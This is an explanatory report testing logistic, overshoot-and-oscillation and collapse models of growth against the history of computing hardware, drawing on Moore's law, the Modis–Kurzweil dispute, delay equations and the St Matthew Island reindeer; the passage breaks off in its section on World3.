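# Do limits to growth apply to computing? Logistic, oscillating and collapsing models tested against hardware history

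## What exponential growth in computing is, and why people expect it to end

Computer chips have improved at a roughly exponential rate for more than sixty years. A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying an electronic circuit made mostly of transistors, which act as electrical switches. In the mid-1960s the most economical chips held about 50 components. By 2020 the processor in an expensive smartphone had about 100 million transistors per square millimetre.

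Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. It appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. For a yearly growth rate g, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), so a quantity that grows 41 percent a year doubles every two years. In fifty years it doubles 25 times, which multiplies it by 2²⁵, or about 33 million. Real chips have come close to this pace. Samuel K. Moore's 2020 article *The Node Is Nonsense* puts the increase in transistors per chip since Intel's first microprocessor of 1971 at about 15 million-fold, which works out to one doubling every 2.06 years.

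Each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined. A quantity at an eighth of some limit is only three doublings away from it, however long it has been growing. So a long record of steady growth does little to reassure people who believe a limit exists.

### Moore's law in 1965 and 1975

The best-known statement of the trend comes from Gordon Moore, who in 1965 directed research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. He drew a line through only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the prediction.

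The published version, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), was an argument about cost. Putting more components on one chip at first makes each component cheaper, because they share the same piece of silicon and package. Past a certain number, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that minimizes this cost changes over time. Moore put it at 50 in 1965, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

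The forecast held, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) examined the sources of the growth. Since 1959, the area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explained a 640-fold increase, but complexity had grown about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and gaps between components. He saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer lines in the next several years, but thought that cleverness could yield at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

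People now call that second rate Moore's law, a name the Computer History Museum credits to the engineer Carver Mead. A third figure, 18 months, comes from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was describing the speed of chips, not the number of components on them. The 1975 revision matters for the rest of this report because one source of growth had nearly run out while the total kept rising exponentially at a lower rate. A smooth curve can hide this, and Moore found it only by examining the sources of growth separately.

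### What Moore's law does not measure

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a leading chip, but people often use the name for several other quantities, which can grow at quite different rates. The closest of these is transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. The table lists the others, with one way each can improve even if density does not.

| Measure | Definition | What can improve it at constant density |
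|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Number of transistors on one chip | A larger chip |
| Clock speed | Steps per second that a processor's circuits take | More power and stronger cooling |
| Energy efficiency | Computing operations per unit of energy | Circuits specialised for one kind of calculation |
| Cost per transistor | Cost of making a chip, divided by its transistors | Fewer defective chips |
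| Price-performance | Computing speed bought per inflation-adjusted dollar | Specialised circuits, or a lower profit margin for the seller |
| Installed computing | Combined speed of all the chips in service | Buying more chips |

The names of process nodes add to the confusion. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, such as "7 nm" or "5 nm" (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). Through the 1970s and 1980s the number referred to a real length on the chip. Each generation cut lengths by about 30 percent, which halved the area of a transistor and so doubled density. In the mid-1990s the names began to diverge from the lengths. By 2011, as Samuel Moore recounts, Intel's 22 nm transistors had gates 26 nm long, and half the spacing between neighbouring wires was 40 nm. On a 5 nm chip the closest wires repeat every 36 nm. A "1 nm" node on a company's plans therefore doesn't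 mean that chips are about to run out of atoms, though the real dimensions do have a limit.

For about three decades the distinctions in the table hardly mattered, because most of these measures rose together. They did so because of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so that power per unit of chip area stays constant. While the rule held, each new generation of chips had more transistors, faster clocks and better energy efficiency. The rule failed in the mid-2000s. Clock speeds, which had climbed from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, levelled off at a few gigahertz, because faster chips would have produced more heat than anyone could affordably remove. Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors to do many calculations in parallel.

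Today the measures grow at different rates even within a single line of products. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted exponential trends to the fastest data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. GPUs do most of the world's AI computing. Their speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, doubled every 1.32 years. The rate at which they exchange data with their memory doubled every 2.68 years, their launch price every 3.39 years and their power consumption every 8.45 years. Programs limited by memory speed have therefore improved at about half the rate that the arithmetic speed suggests.

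Buyers care most about price-performance, the computing speed they get per dollar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more computing speed each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. Price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then grew at close to a doubling per year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over sales.

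The amount of computing in the world grows faster still, because buyers keep spending more. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. The combined speed of the new chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is slower than the roughly sixfold yearly growth Epoch gives for 2023. A rough calculation from Epoch's quarterly figures shows that most of the growth between the first quarter of 2023 and the last of 2025 came from higher spending. Quarterly spending on the chips Epoch covers rose from about $4 billion to $60 billion in constant dollars, a factor of 16, while speed per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. Together, these increased the computing sold per quarter 40-fold. Spending could reach a limit while chips keep improving, or the reverse, so a claim that "computing" will stop growing is unclear unless it specifies the measure.

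### Plateau, oscillation and crash

The expectation that exponential growth must end comes from the study of populations and is much older than computers. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that an unchecked human population doubles about every 25 years, while the food supply grows only by a fixed amount in the same time. He concluded that hunger and disease must hold the population down. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst expressed this idea as an equation in which growth slows as the population approaches a maximum. The resulting logistic curve, or S-curve, is nearly exponential at first and flattens near the maximum, which ecologists call the carrying capacity.

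A plateau of this kind is the gentlest of three endings that population biologists describe. It requires scarcity to slow growth promptly. If births fall as soon as each additional animal leaves a little less food for the others, the population settles at the ceiling. Often the effect comes late, because animals born in a good year keep breeding after food has become scarce. The population then overshoots, meaning that it grows past the level its surroundings can support and later falls. If the food recovers, the population can oscillate above and below the ceiling for a long time, which is the second ending. The third is a crash, in which the excess population damages the resource itself, for instance by grazing a pasture down to the roots, and the ceiling falls along with the population.

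In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens applied this thinking to the whole industrial economy in *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome. Using a computer model called World3, they concluded that unchanged growth would reach the planet's limits within a hundred years, and that the most likely result was a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industrial capacity. Their chromium example shows why exponential growth makes limits seem near. Known reserves would have lasted 420 years at the rate of consumption then, but only 95 years if consumption grew by 2.6 percent a year. With that growth, even five times the reserves would last only 154 years.

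The economist Julian Simon rejected the premise that the stock of resources is fixed. He argued that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices lead people to find more of a material, use less of it, or replace it, as shipbuilders replaced wood with iron. People have since applied both arguments to computing almost unchanged.

### How the dispute entered AI forecasting

In the 1980s, forecasters began using hardware trends to predict when human-level AI would arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would have the necessary power by 2010 if the rate of improvement held. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil extended the exponential trend back to machines older than the chip and forward through the twenty-first century. He expected $4,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain in 2019, and $1,000 to buy that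 of a thousand brains in 2029.

Critics answered that exponential growth does not last. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, accused Kurzweil of mistaking a logistic curve for an exponential one, which is easy to do because the two are nearly identical early on. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig noted that improvement in any one area of technology has tended to speed up and then level off. Kurzweil replied that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limit.

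The current form of the objection is the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-shaped curves. A 2026 blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that this is true. Epidemics slow when few people remain to infect, and the airspeed record has stood since the last type of engine reached its limit. But the slogan doesn't include a date for the slowdown. The post's main example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted a sigmoid to measurements of how long a software task AI models can complete half the time. The paper found that growth had peaked on 6 June 2025 and judged an approaching plateau plausible, while allowing that exponential growth might also continue. The next model released after the analysis departed from the fitted curve. This episode concerns the capabilities of AI systems,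 not the chips they run on, so it is evidence against a forecasting method more than against any limit to hardware.

Timing matters most to anyone who bases a forecast on hardware. Suppose a prediction requires ten more doublings of price-performance, a factor of 1,024. If only three remain, the improvement is 8-fold, 128 times less than the prediction requires. Even without a ceiling, a slower pace can make a large difference. Kurzweil's two figures, one brain per $4,000 and then a thousand brains per $1,000, imply a 4,000-fold improvement, or twelve doublings in ten years. At the 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, ten years contain about six doublings, an improvement of about 60-fold.

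### The positions and the questions that divide them

This history has led to five positions. The first is that computing follows a logistic curve and will level off gradually. The second is that computing will overshoot, with builders adding more capacity than demand, electricity or materials can support, and that the industry will then oscillate or collapse. The third is that physics limits growth, because atoms have a fixed size and every operation gives off heat. The fourth is that the cost of factories or the supply of materials will stop growth well before physics does. The fifth, which contradicts the other four, is that computing advances through a succession of S-curves, in which each technology saturates and is replaced by one with a higher ceiling, so the long-run curve keeps climbing.

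These positions overlap. Physics and cost are reasons for a limit, while a plateau and a collapse are ways of arriving at one, and a person can consistently believe that today's silicon chips will follow a logistic curve and that something else will replace them. The real disagreements come down to four questions that evidence can help to settle:

- Can anyone estimate a ceiling while growth still looks exponential?
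- Which measures of hardware progress have slowed, and which have not?
- How did earlier predictions of the end of hardware progress turn out?
- When chips or their inputs become scarce, does the market slow down, go through a price cycle, or collapse?

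## The case that computing follows a logistic curve

The argument that computing will level off borrows Verhulst's equation for a population with limited food. If X is the size of the population at time t, then

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

The left side is the speed of growth, in units added per year. M is the ceiling. The constant a is the growth rate the population would have if nothing held it back, so a = 0.35 means doubling about every two years. The factor X is the current population, which matters because twice as many rabbits have twice as many young. The factor (1 − X/M) is the share of the ceiling still unfilled. It is close to 1 while the population is small, which makes early growth almost exponential, and it falls to zero at the ceiling.

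The solution is easiest to find by following the ratio of what has been achieved to what remains, X/(M − X). Under the equation this ratio grows exponentially at the constant rate a, from beginning to end. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025), an article on power-generation technologies, recommends plotting this ratio for that reason. Setting it equal to e^(a(t − t0)) and solving for X gives

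X = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t0)))

Here t0 is the inflection point, when X reaches half of M. The percentage growth rate is a(1 − X/M). When X is 10 percent of the ceiling M, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth from its initial value, so a doubling time that started at two years has lengthened to 2.2 years. When X is half of M, the doubling time is four years.

### Modis's argument

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) reviewed Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and applied this equation to computing. Kurzweil predicts a "singularity" in 2045, when people will greatly extend their intelligence by merging with machines. He agrees that exponential growth has limits, but thinks they are too distant to matter before then. Modis replied that anyone who accepts that limits exist should try to work out how far away they are.

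An exponential curve can't be used for this because it has no landmarks. Kurzweil wrote of a "knee" where growth becomes explosive, but the knee's position depends on the scale of the graph. Modis drew the same exponential at four vertical scales and moved its apparent knee from time 70 to time 7. A logistic curve does have landmarks, its midpoint and its ceiling. If growth processes tend to reach their knee at a typical fraction of the ceiling, then we can predict how much growth remains in a trend that is at its knee today.

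*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) contains the fullest version of the argument. It begins with the point at which a logistic curve stops looking exponential. Let p be the fraction of the ceiling M reached so far, so that X = pM. Further back in time, the logistic curve approaches the exponential M·e^(a(t − t0)), which equals M·p/(1 − p). The exponential therefore exceeds the logistic by p/(1 − p) of the logistic's current value. The gap is 11 percent at p = 10 percent, 33 percent at p = 25 percent, and 100 percent at the midpoint.

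Modis expects most readers to agree that a 15 percent gap is impossible to overlook. The gap reaches this size when the current level is 13 percent of the ceiling (p = 13 percent). The ceiling is then 1/0.13 = 7.7 times the current level, which Modis rounds to sevenfold.

The chapter then redefines the knee as the time when a process that still looks exponential begins to have a serious impact on society. To look exponential, the process must still be below about 13 percent of its ceiling. Modis bases the lower limit on an analogy with infant mortality. Rabbits can eat a tree seedling that is less than a tenth of its final height, and larger animals can trample it. Modis argues that a growth process likewise can't matter much until it has reached a tenth of its potential.

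Three cases are meant to confirm this. Total US oil production was at 7 percent of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport. World population was at 8 percent when its rapid rise began. Modis put the number of transistors on a microprocessor at 12.5 percent in 2012. These cases place the knee at roughly 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling, which leaves at most a 14-fold rise. In a shorter statement, *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis puts the remaining growth at between seven and ten times.

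Even a much looser version would rule out Kurzweil's long-range forecasts. In 2006 Modis allowed up to 100-fold growth beyond the knee. On Kurzweil's trend, supercomputers would reach 6×10²³ operations per second in 2045. Growing 100-fold from there would take them to 6×10²⁵ (Modis wrote "less than 10²⁵"), far short of the 10⁵⁰ and beyond that Kurzweil had forecast.

### Why the calculation gives a minimum

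An invisible bend sets only a minimum for the remaining growth. If nobody can see a gap, then p is below 13 percent and at least 7.7-fold growth remains. The curve would look just as exponential if the true figure were a hundredfold or a millionfold. Modis acknowledges this in the chapter, describing "at least a 7-fold increase remaining" at this point. The maximum comes entirely from the separate assumption about the seedling.

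That assumption is weak. What a computer can do depends on its speed, not on how much faster later computers will be, just as a seedling's safety from rabbits depends on its current height and not on how tall the tree will grow. At the historical pace of one doubling every 2.06 years, a leading chip in 1995 had about 1/4,500 as many transistors as one in 2020, so it had reached no more than 0.02 percent of any ceiling. Yet Modis dates the internet to 1995 and lists it among the 28 most important milestones since the Big Bang.

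The two limits, 10 and 13 percent of the ceiling, are also close together. A logistic curve that starts with a two-year doubling time grows from one to the other in about ten months. If both limits were right, computing could have been both important and apparently exponential for only that long.

The three cases also don't provide independent support. To place microprocessors on the curve, Modis took Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips, which meant at most 2³ = 8-fold growth, and divided 1 by 8. The resulting 12.5 percent follows from an assumed ceiling, so it can't be evidence about where ceilings lie. In 2006, when Moore's figure was five generations, the same method put microprocessors at about 3 percent. That year Modis also placed the oil knee at 10 percent and the population knee at 8 or 28 percent, depending on when the "explosion" began. The range narrowed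 from 3–28 percent to 7–13 percent mainly because Modis chose different knees.

The argument holds up only as a warning about timing. On a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of two years, growth reaches its midpoint only 5.5 years after the gap from exponential growth reaches 15 percent, and 90 percent of the ceiling less than 12 years after that gap appears. Decades of clean exponential growth are equally compatible with a plateau little more than a decade away and one a century away.

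### The predictions and the quality of the fits

Modis made specific predictions in 2012, several of them about trends that Kurzweil had presented as exponential.

| Quantity | Position on the curve, according to Modis | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per microprocessor | About 12.5 percent of the ceiling | Less than 8-fold growth left, with a ceiling by the late 2020s |
| Total US crude oil production since 1859 | Below the exponential trend since 1951 | A ceiling about 14 times the total reached by the early 1930s |
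| Internet users | At the ceiling in the US | 72 percent of people in the US, not much above 67 percent in the EU, and a rise from 18 to 33 percent elsewhere within ten years |
| US GDP, adjusted for inflation | Almost at the midpoint | A growth rate that falls progressively from 2013 |

Some of these forecasts allow for later growth. Modis expected a lull of about 20 years in microchips, after which new S-curves might begin around 2030, and thought that internet use would eventually grow again in Africa, China and India. The ceiling date for transistors was an assumption. Modis required the curve to level off by the late 2020s, calling this a conservative constraint, and fitted the rest to the data.

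The criticism of Kurzweil's own curve fitting is more convincing. Kurzweil printed correlation coefficients (R²) near 1 beside the exponential curves, but these don't confirm that the growth was exponential. Correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall in proportion. As Modis pointed out, a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one have a perfect correlation of 1, although either would be a terrible description of the other. A curve properly fitted to the data can't be that wrong, but its R² can stay near 1 even if growth slows in the last few points, because the overall rise dominates R² when a quantity has grown a million-fold.

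Modis prefers chi-square, which sums the squared distances between curve and data, each scaled by its uncertainty. Smaller values mean a better fit. For US GDP, the logistic curve scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250. This comparison is somewhat unfair because an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling. The logistic therefore has one more adjustable constant and can never do worse on this measure. A fair test has to penalise the extra constant.

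*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) compares growth models using the densest chip made each year from 1959 to 2013 by Fairchild or, later, Intel. It scores them with the corrected Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises added constants. Lower scores are better. An exponential whose doubling time changed once, from 17 months to 33, scored −26. Two successive logistic curves scored −40, and six scored −46. In each of the six curves, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then barely changed for at least three.

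Burg and Ausubel's evidence for S-curves in computing is better than anything in Modis's chapter, but it shows repeated plateaus that ended when new manufacturing techniques arrived, not the final plateau that a single logistic curve describes. They forecast a last plateau after one or two more pulses by drawing a further curve through only six inflection points. They call this step speculative and note that their models describe the trend without explaining its causes.

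### What could play the part of food

The spread of a new product can slow just as a rabbit population does when it runs out of grass, or an epidemic when it runs out of people to infect. People hear about the product from those who already have it, and sales slow as the number of people without it shrinks. The ceiling is the number of possible buyers, such as a country's population in the case of internet use, and anyone can estimate it while sales are still growing exponentially.

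Technical performance has no such population. A faster chip doesn't use up a stock of speed that the next chip will need. Kurzweil made this objection in a reply published with the chapter by Modis: "Obviously the number of people doing anything is going to saturate." He argued that calculations per second per constant dollar are a different kind of measure. He accepted that physics will eventually limit this measure too, but estimated that a trillions-fold improvement was still possible.

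Research on technological change often makes the same distinction. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) models performance as an exponential, citing one study that found this pattern in 28 technologies and another that covered 57. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) calls the pattern a "Generalized Moore's Law". Neither paper rules out a ceiling, because the early part of a logistic curve would produce the same data. But the analogy with rabbits can't be taken for granted, and anyone who predicts a logistic curve for performance should identify what is running out.

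Modis expects computing power to stay at least 25 orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's 10⁵⁰, mostly because people will stop wanting more of it, just as they stopped asking for faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. If demand levels off, growth could follow an S-curve, but there was no sign of this in AI chips between 2023 and 2025, when spending on them rose steeply.

The wasted chip surface behind Moore's "cleverness" is a closer match to the rabbits' grass. It was a finite stock that each improvement depleted, so Moore could estimate in 1975 how little remained. Other possible stocks include the room to shrink transistors and the money available for new factories.

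Even if computing has a real limit, its growth need not follow a logistic curve. The logistic equation requires the percentage growth rate to fall from the start, in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Growth could also continue at full speed until it reached a barrier and then stop abruptly. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) lists several other S-shaped curves that forecasters use. One of them, the Gompertz curve, has its inflection point at 37 percent of the ceiling instead of 50, so the same inflection point would imply a ceiling 2.7 times the level at that point instead of twice that level. Modis's 13 percent calculation holds only for the logistic curve.

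### Recent versions

Several recent papers apply logistic curves to computing without settling what is scarce. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models every technology as growing logistically towards its own ceiling, which rises when related technologies develop. This could explain why an old technology sometimes starts growing again. The paper describes the ceiling as "the carrying capacity of the market", but the growing quantity may be performance, production or demand. A market can limit how many chips people buy, but clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s because of heat, not a lack of buyers.

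Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a logistic curve to the average number of transistors in new GPUs from 1982 to 2022 and concluded that growth would approach saturation after 2035. In their main analysis, they fitted a sum of several logistic curves to the cumulative number of famous AI systems. They estimated that the current wave would grow fastest in about 2024 and expected it to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. Both ceilings come from the shape of the fitted curves, not from an independent estimate of a resource that will run out. The number of famous systems is also a weak measure of how capable each one is.

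For AI capabilities, Ge and colleagues offered more of a mechanism for the sigmoid they fitted to task lengths. They treated a model's ability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own S-curve. Growth looks exponential as long as a new technology takes off when an older one slows, and it ends if the breakthroughs stop. This explanation is plausible, but the ceiling depends on how many breakthroughs are still to come, which can't be determined from the fit.

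*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) extends the argument to the whole of human history, using 14 milestones from the domestication of fire to the emergence of AI in 2023. Modis assumes that all 14 were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. Milestones that come closer together must then have added more complexity. The resulting curve peaks at about the present, and Modis forecasts that the next milestone will arrive around 2050 to 2052 and add less complexity than AI did. The result depends heavily on which events are chosen as milestones. Modis suggested in 2012 that recent milestones may seem crowded together only because people remember recent events better.

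The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* makes a simpler version of the argument. It compares AI to bacteria that multiply until they reach the edge of the dish, and lists computing power, algorithms and training data among the things that could run out. It argues, correctly, that a single constraint is enough to end exponential growth, but this leaves open the level at which growth ends. One commenter agreed that progress would follow a sigmoid, and expected it to level off "at far stronger than human level".

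## The case that growth will overshoot, then oscillate or collapse

The logistic equation assumes that growth slows as soon as room runs out. But a chip factory takes years to build, so a company that orders one during a shortage may open it during a glut. If many companies do this together, the industry overshoots. Population biologists have studied such overshoots for about a century, and their models help show which conditions lead to a small wobble, an endless cycle or a crash.

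### When the response comes late

In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson considered the water flea *Daphnia*. The size of its clutch depends on how much food there was while the eggs were forming, not on how much is left when they hatch. In the meantime other females release their own young, so the new ones may hatch into water that is already full. Hutchinson added this delay, τ, to the logistic equation. With N for the population, r for its growth rate when nothing holds it back, and K for the ceiling,

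dN/dt = rN(t)(1 − N(t − τ)/K)

The factor in brackets now depends on the population τ years ago. When the population first reaches K, this factor is still positive because the earlier population was below K. Growth doesn't stop until τ years later, when the population is already above K.

The outcome depends on the growth rate multiplied by the delay, rτ. *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* (Ruan, 2006) gives the thresholds. If rτ is below 1/e, or about 0.37, the population approaches the ceiling smoothly. Between 0.37 and π/2, or about 1.57, it swings above and below the ceiling, but the swings die out. Above 1.57, it cycles indefinitely.

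The upper threshold comes from the equation's behaviour near the ceiling, where a small deviation n from K follows dn/dt = −r·n(t − τ). A steady swing n = cos(νt) satisfies this only if ν = r and ντ = π/2, so rτ must equal π/2. One full swing then takes 2π/ν = 4τ, or four delays: one to climb from the ceiling to the peak, one to fall back, one to reach the bottom and one to recover. This calculation applies only to small deviations. The mathematician E. M. Wright showed in 1955 that a population of any starting size settles at the ceiling if rτ is below 1.5, and conjectured the same up to π/2. *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) covers the remaining cases.

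Laboratory populations do cycle this way. A. J. Nicholson kept Australian sheep blowflies for nearly two years and saw their numbers rise and fall every 35 to 40 days. Hutchinson's equation has the right mechanism and reproduces the cycle, but only with a delay of about 9 days, 40 percent shorter than the roughly 15 days the flies took to mature. As Ruan recounts, Gurney and colleagues obtained the right delay in 1980 from a different equation, in which crowding reduces the number of eggs that become adults and adults die at a steady rate.

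### The delay applied to chip factories

If chip-making capacity doubles every two years and a new factory takes three years to build, the growth rate r is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 a year, and the delay τ is three years, so rτ is about 1.0. Capacity would overshoot its ceiling and then settle. Solving the equation numerically from a small start gives a first peak 31 percent above the ceiling, then a low 16 percent below it, and then, about 14 years after the first peak, a second peak 8 percent above it.

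Suppose capacity grows fourfold each year and the lag is two years. Then r is ln 4, or about 1.39, and rτ is about 2.8, well inside the range of lasting cycles. The table gives the longest lag that each growth rate allows.

| Growth of capacity | r per year | Longest lag without overshoot | Longest lag at which swings die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 0.35 | 1.1 years | 4.5 years |
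| Tripling every year | 1.10 | 4 months | 17 months |
| Quadrupling every year | 1.39 | 3 months | 14 months |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. That growth rate corresponds to the middle row and leaves little time to react.

These figures hold only near a fixed ceiling. Far below it, N(t − τ)/K is close to zero, and growth is exponential whatever the delay. If the ceiling rises as fast as capacity, for instance because people find new uses for cheaper computing, capacity may never catch up with it. The equation therefore can't predict whether or when an overshoot will happen.

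The model also exaggerates the swings. With fourfold growth and a two-year lag, capacity first peaks at about six times the ceiling, then falls below a thousandth of the ceiling. A fly population can shrink that fast, but companies don't demolish 99.9 percent of an industry's factories in a few years.

A more basic weakness is that the equation leaves out any immediate response. A chipmaker can read about its rivals' building plans and see prices fall, whereas *Daphnia* can't tell how many eggs other females are carrying. Ruan also analyses a version in which growth responds partly to the present population and partly to the past one. If the immediate part is at least as strong as the delayed part, the population settles however long the delay. A weaker immediate response also helps; in the fourfold example, the swings would die out if slightly more than a quarter of the total response were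 immediate.

The result also depends on how the delay enters the equation. Arino, Wang and Wolkowicz (2006) derived an alternative delayed logistic equation in which the population either settles at a ceiling or, if the delay is too long, dies out. *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019) contrasts Hutchinson's equation, which can oscillate, with this one and another that has the same properties. To argue that the chip industry must cycle, one would therefore have to show both that factories take a long time to build and that companies fail to allow for those already under construction.

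### Growth in separate steps

Many insects breed once a year and die before their young hatch. Their populations change in jumps, and each jump can carry them past the ceiling. May (1976), in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics*, reviewed the simplest equation of this kind, the logistic map:

X(t+1) = aX(t)(1 − X(t))

Here X is the population in one generation, as a fraction of the level that would leave no survivors in the next. The constant a is the factor by which a small population multiplies per generation. The population is steady at X = 1 − 1/a, and each generation multiplies a small deviation from that level by 2 − a. At a = 2.5, 2 − a is −0.5, so an excess becomes a shortfall half as large, and the swings shrink. At a = 3.2, it is −1.2, and the swings grow until the population alternates between 0.51 and 0.80.

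| Growth factor a | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | The population dies out |
| 1 to 3 | It settles at 1 − 1/a |
| 3 to 3.57 | It repeats a cycle of 2 generations, then of 4, 8, 16 and so on as a rises |
| 3.57 to 4 | It is chaotic, apart from narrow ranges of a with regular cycles |
| Above 4 | It can overshoot so far that it becomes extinct |

In the chaotic range, the numbers look random even though the equation has no random term. Forecasters then can't tell from the data alone whether fluctuations come from outside shocks or from the industry's own dynamics.

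The threshold for instability depends on the formula. May also discusses the equation X(t+1) = X(t)·e^(r(1 − X(t))), which stays stable up to r = 2. At that limit, a small population multiplies 7.4-fold per generation, compared with threefold at the limit of the logistic map. May mentions economic uses, including models of commodity prices and business cycles. For chips, a "generation" would be a round of investment in which every company responds at once to the prices of the previous round. In practice, companies open factories at different times and revise their plans in between, which should make such jumps smaller.

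Modis also links the logistic curve to chaos, citing theoretical work in which growth fluctuates chaotically as it nears its ceiling. Modis and Debecker argued in 1992 that such fluctuations may also come before the steep rise. The later fluctuations can be understood intuitively as a search for equilibrium, and the earlier ones as the same infant mortality that Modis used to place the knee.

The logistic map supports only part of this. Near the ceiling, the population fluctuates if the growth parameter a is above 3, and becomes chaotic only if a is above about 3.57. A slower-growing population settles down. A small population grows almost exponentially, without fluctuating, so early turbulence needs another cause, such as bad luck at a few companies. A burst of instability in the chip market is therefore weak evidence that computing is near its ceiling, especially if instability can occur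 at either end of the curve.

### Predators, prey and a falling ceiling

In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently found a way for populations to cycle without a fixed ceiling or an explicit delay. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators:

dx/dt = αx − βxy
dy/dt = δxy − γy

Prey multiply at the rate α, and predators eat them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet. Predators multiply when they eat and otherwise die off at the rate γ. When prey are plentiful, predators increase until they eat prey faster than the prey can breed. Prey become scarce, predators starve, and the prey recover. In these equations the cycle repeats forever, and the size of the swings depends on the starting populations. If a limited food supply also restrains the prey, the swings shrink until the populations settle.

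If α is zero, the prey can't replace themselves. The predators increase while x is above γ/δ, then decline towards extinction, so the cycle becomes a single rise and fall. This is the simplest model of a population that destroys its own carrying capacity by consuming a stock that isn't replenished.

The standard real example is a herd of reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea. The US Coast Guard released 24 females and 5 males there in August 1944 as a food reserve, and abandoned the island soon afterwards. The biologist David Klein counted the animals over the next two decades, and Lee (2023), in *Note to File*, reproduces much of Klein's 1968 paper. The herd grew to about 1,350 in 1957 and 6,000 in 1963. In 1966 Klein found 42 live reindeer, only one of them male, among scattered skeletons. The skeletons had no marrow fat left, a sign of starvation. The last reindeer died in the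 1980s.

The headcount gave little warning. Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958) put the herd's growth at 34 percent a year until 1957, and Klein's counts imply 28 percent a year from then until 1963. Over the whole period the herd doubled about every two and a half years, not much slower than transistor counts under Moore's law. Someone who extended the curve in the summer of 1963 would have expected about 7,700 animals a year later.

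Klein found that the reindeer's average body weight fell by 38 percent among adult females and 43 percent among adult males between 1957 and 1963. Grazing had removed almost all the lichen the herd depended on in winter. The herd then faced a winter with the deepest snow in 20 years of records from the nearest islands with weather stations. Klein concluded that food supply, interacting with the climate, had controlled the population.

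*St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (Miller, Barry and Calvert, 2005) attributes the crash almost entirely to the weather. Klein had reported a fall from 75 to 60 calves per 100 cows between 1957 and 1963, but the higher figure came from an unrepresentative sample, and the corrected ratio was about 60 in both years. The reindeer had lost weight since 1957, when they were exceptionally fat, but they still weighed about as much as mainland reindeer. Miller and colleagues argue that the herd would have declined over several years if food had simply run out. Other herds have crashed in a single winter at low density, when snow or ice covered their food.

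The two accounts partly agree. Miller and colleagues accept that heavy grazing would soon have affected the herd, and Klein's account includes the snow. The weather explains the timing and speed of the crash, while depletion explains the island's lasting inability to support a herd of that size. *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming* (Klein and Shulski, 2009) found that by 2005 the lichen had recovered to only 12 percent of its level on a neighbouring island that the reindeer never reached. A warmer, drier climate had slowed its return.

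### World3

World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, combines delay and depletion across the whole economy. It has five linked parts: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) identifies two loops that drive exponential growth in the model. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More investment creates more industrial capital, which makes more investment possible.

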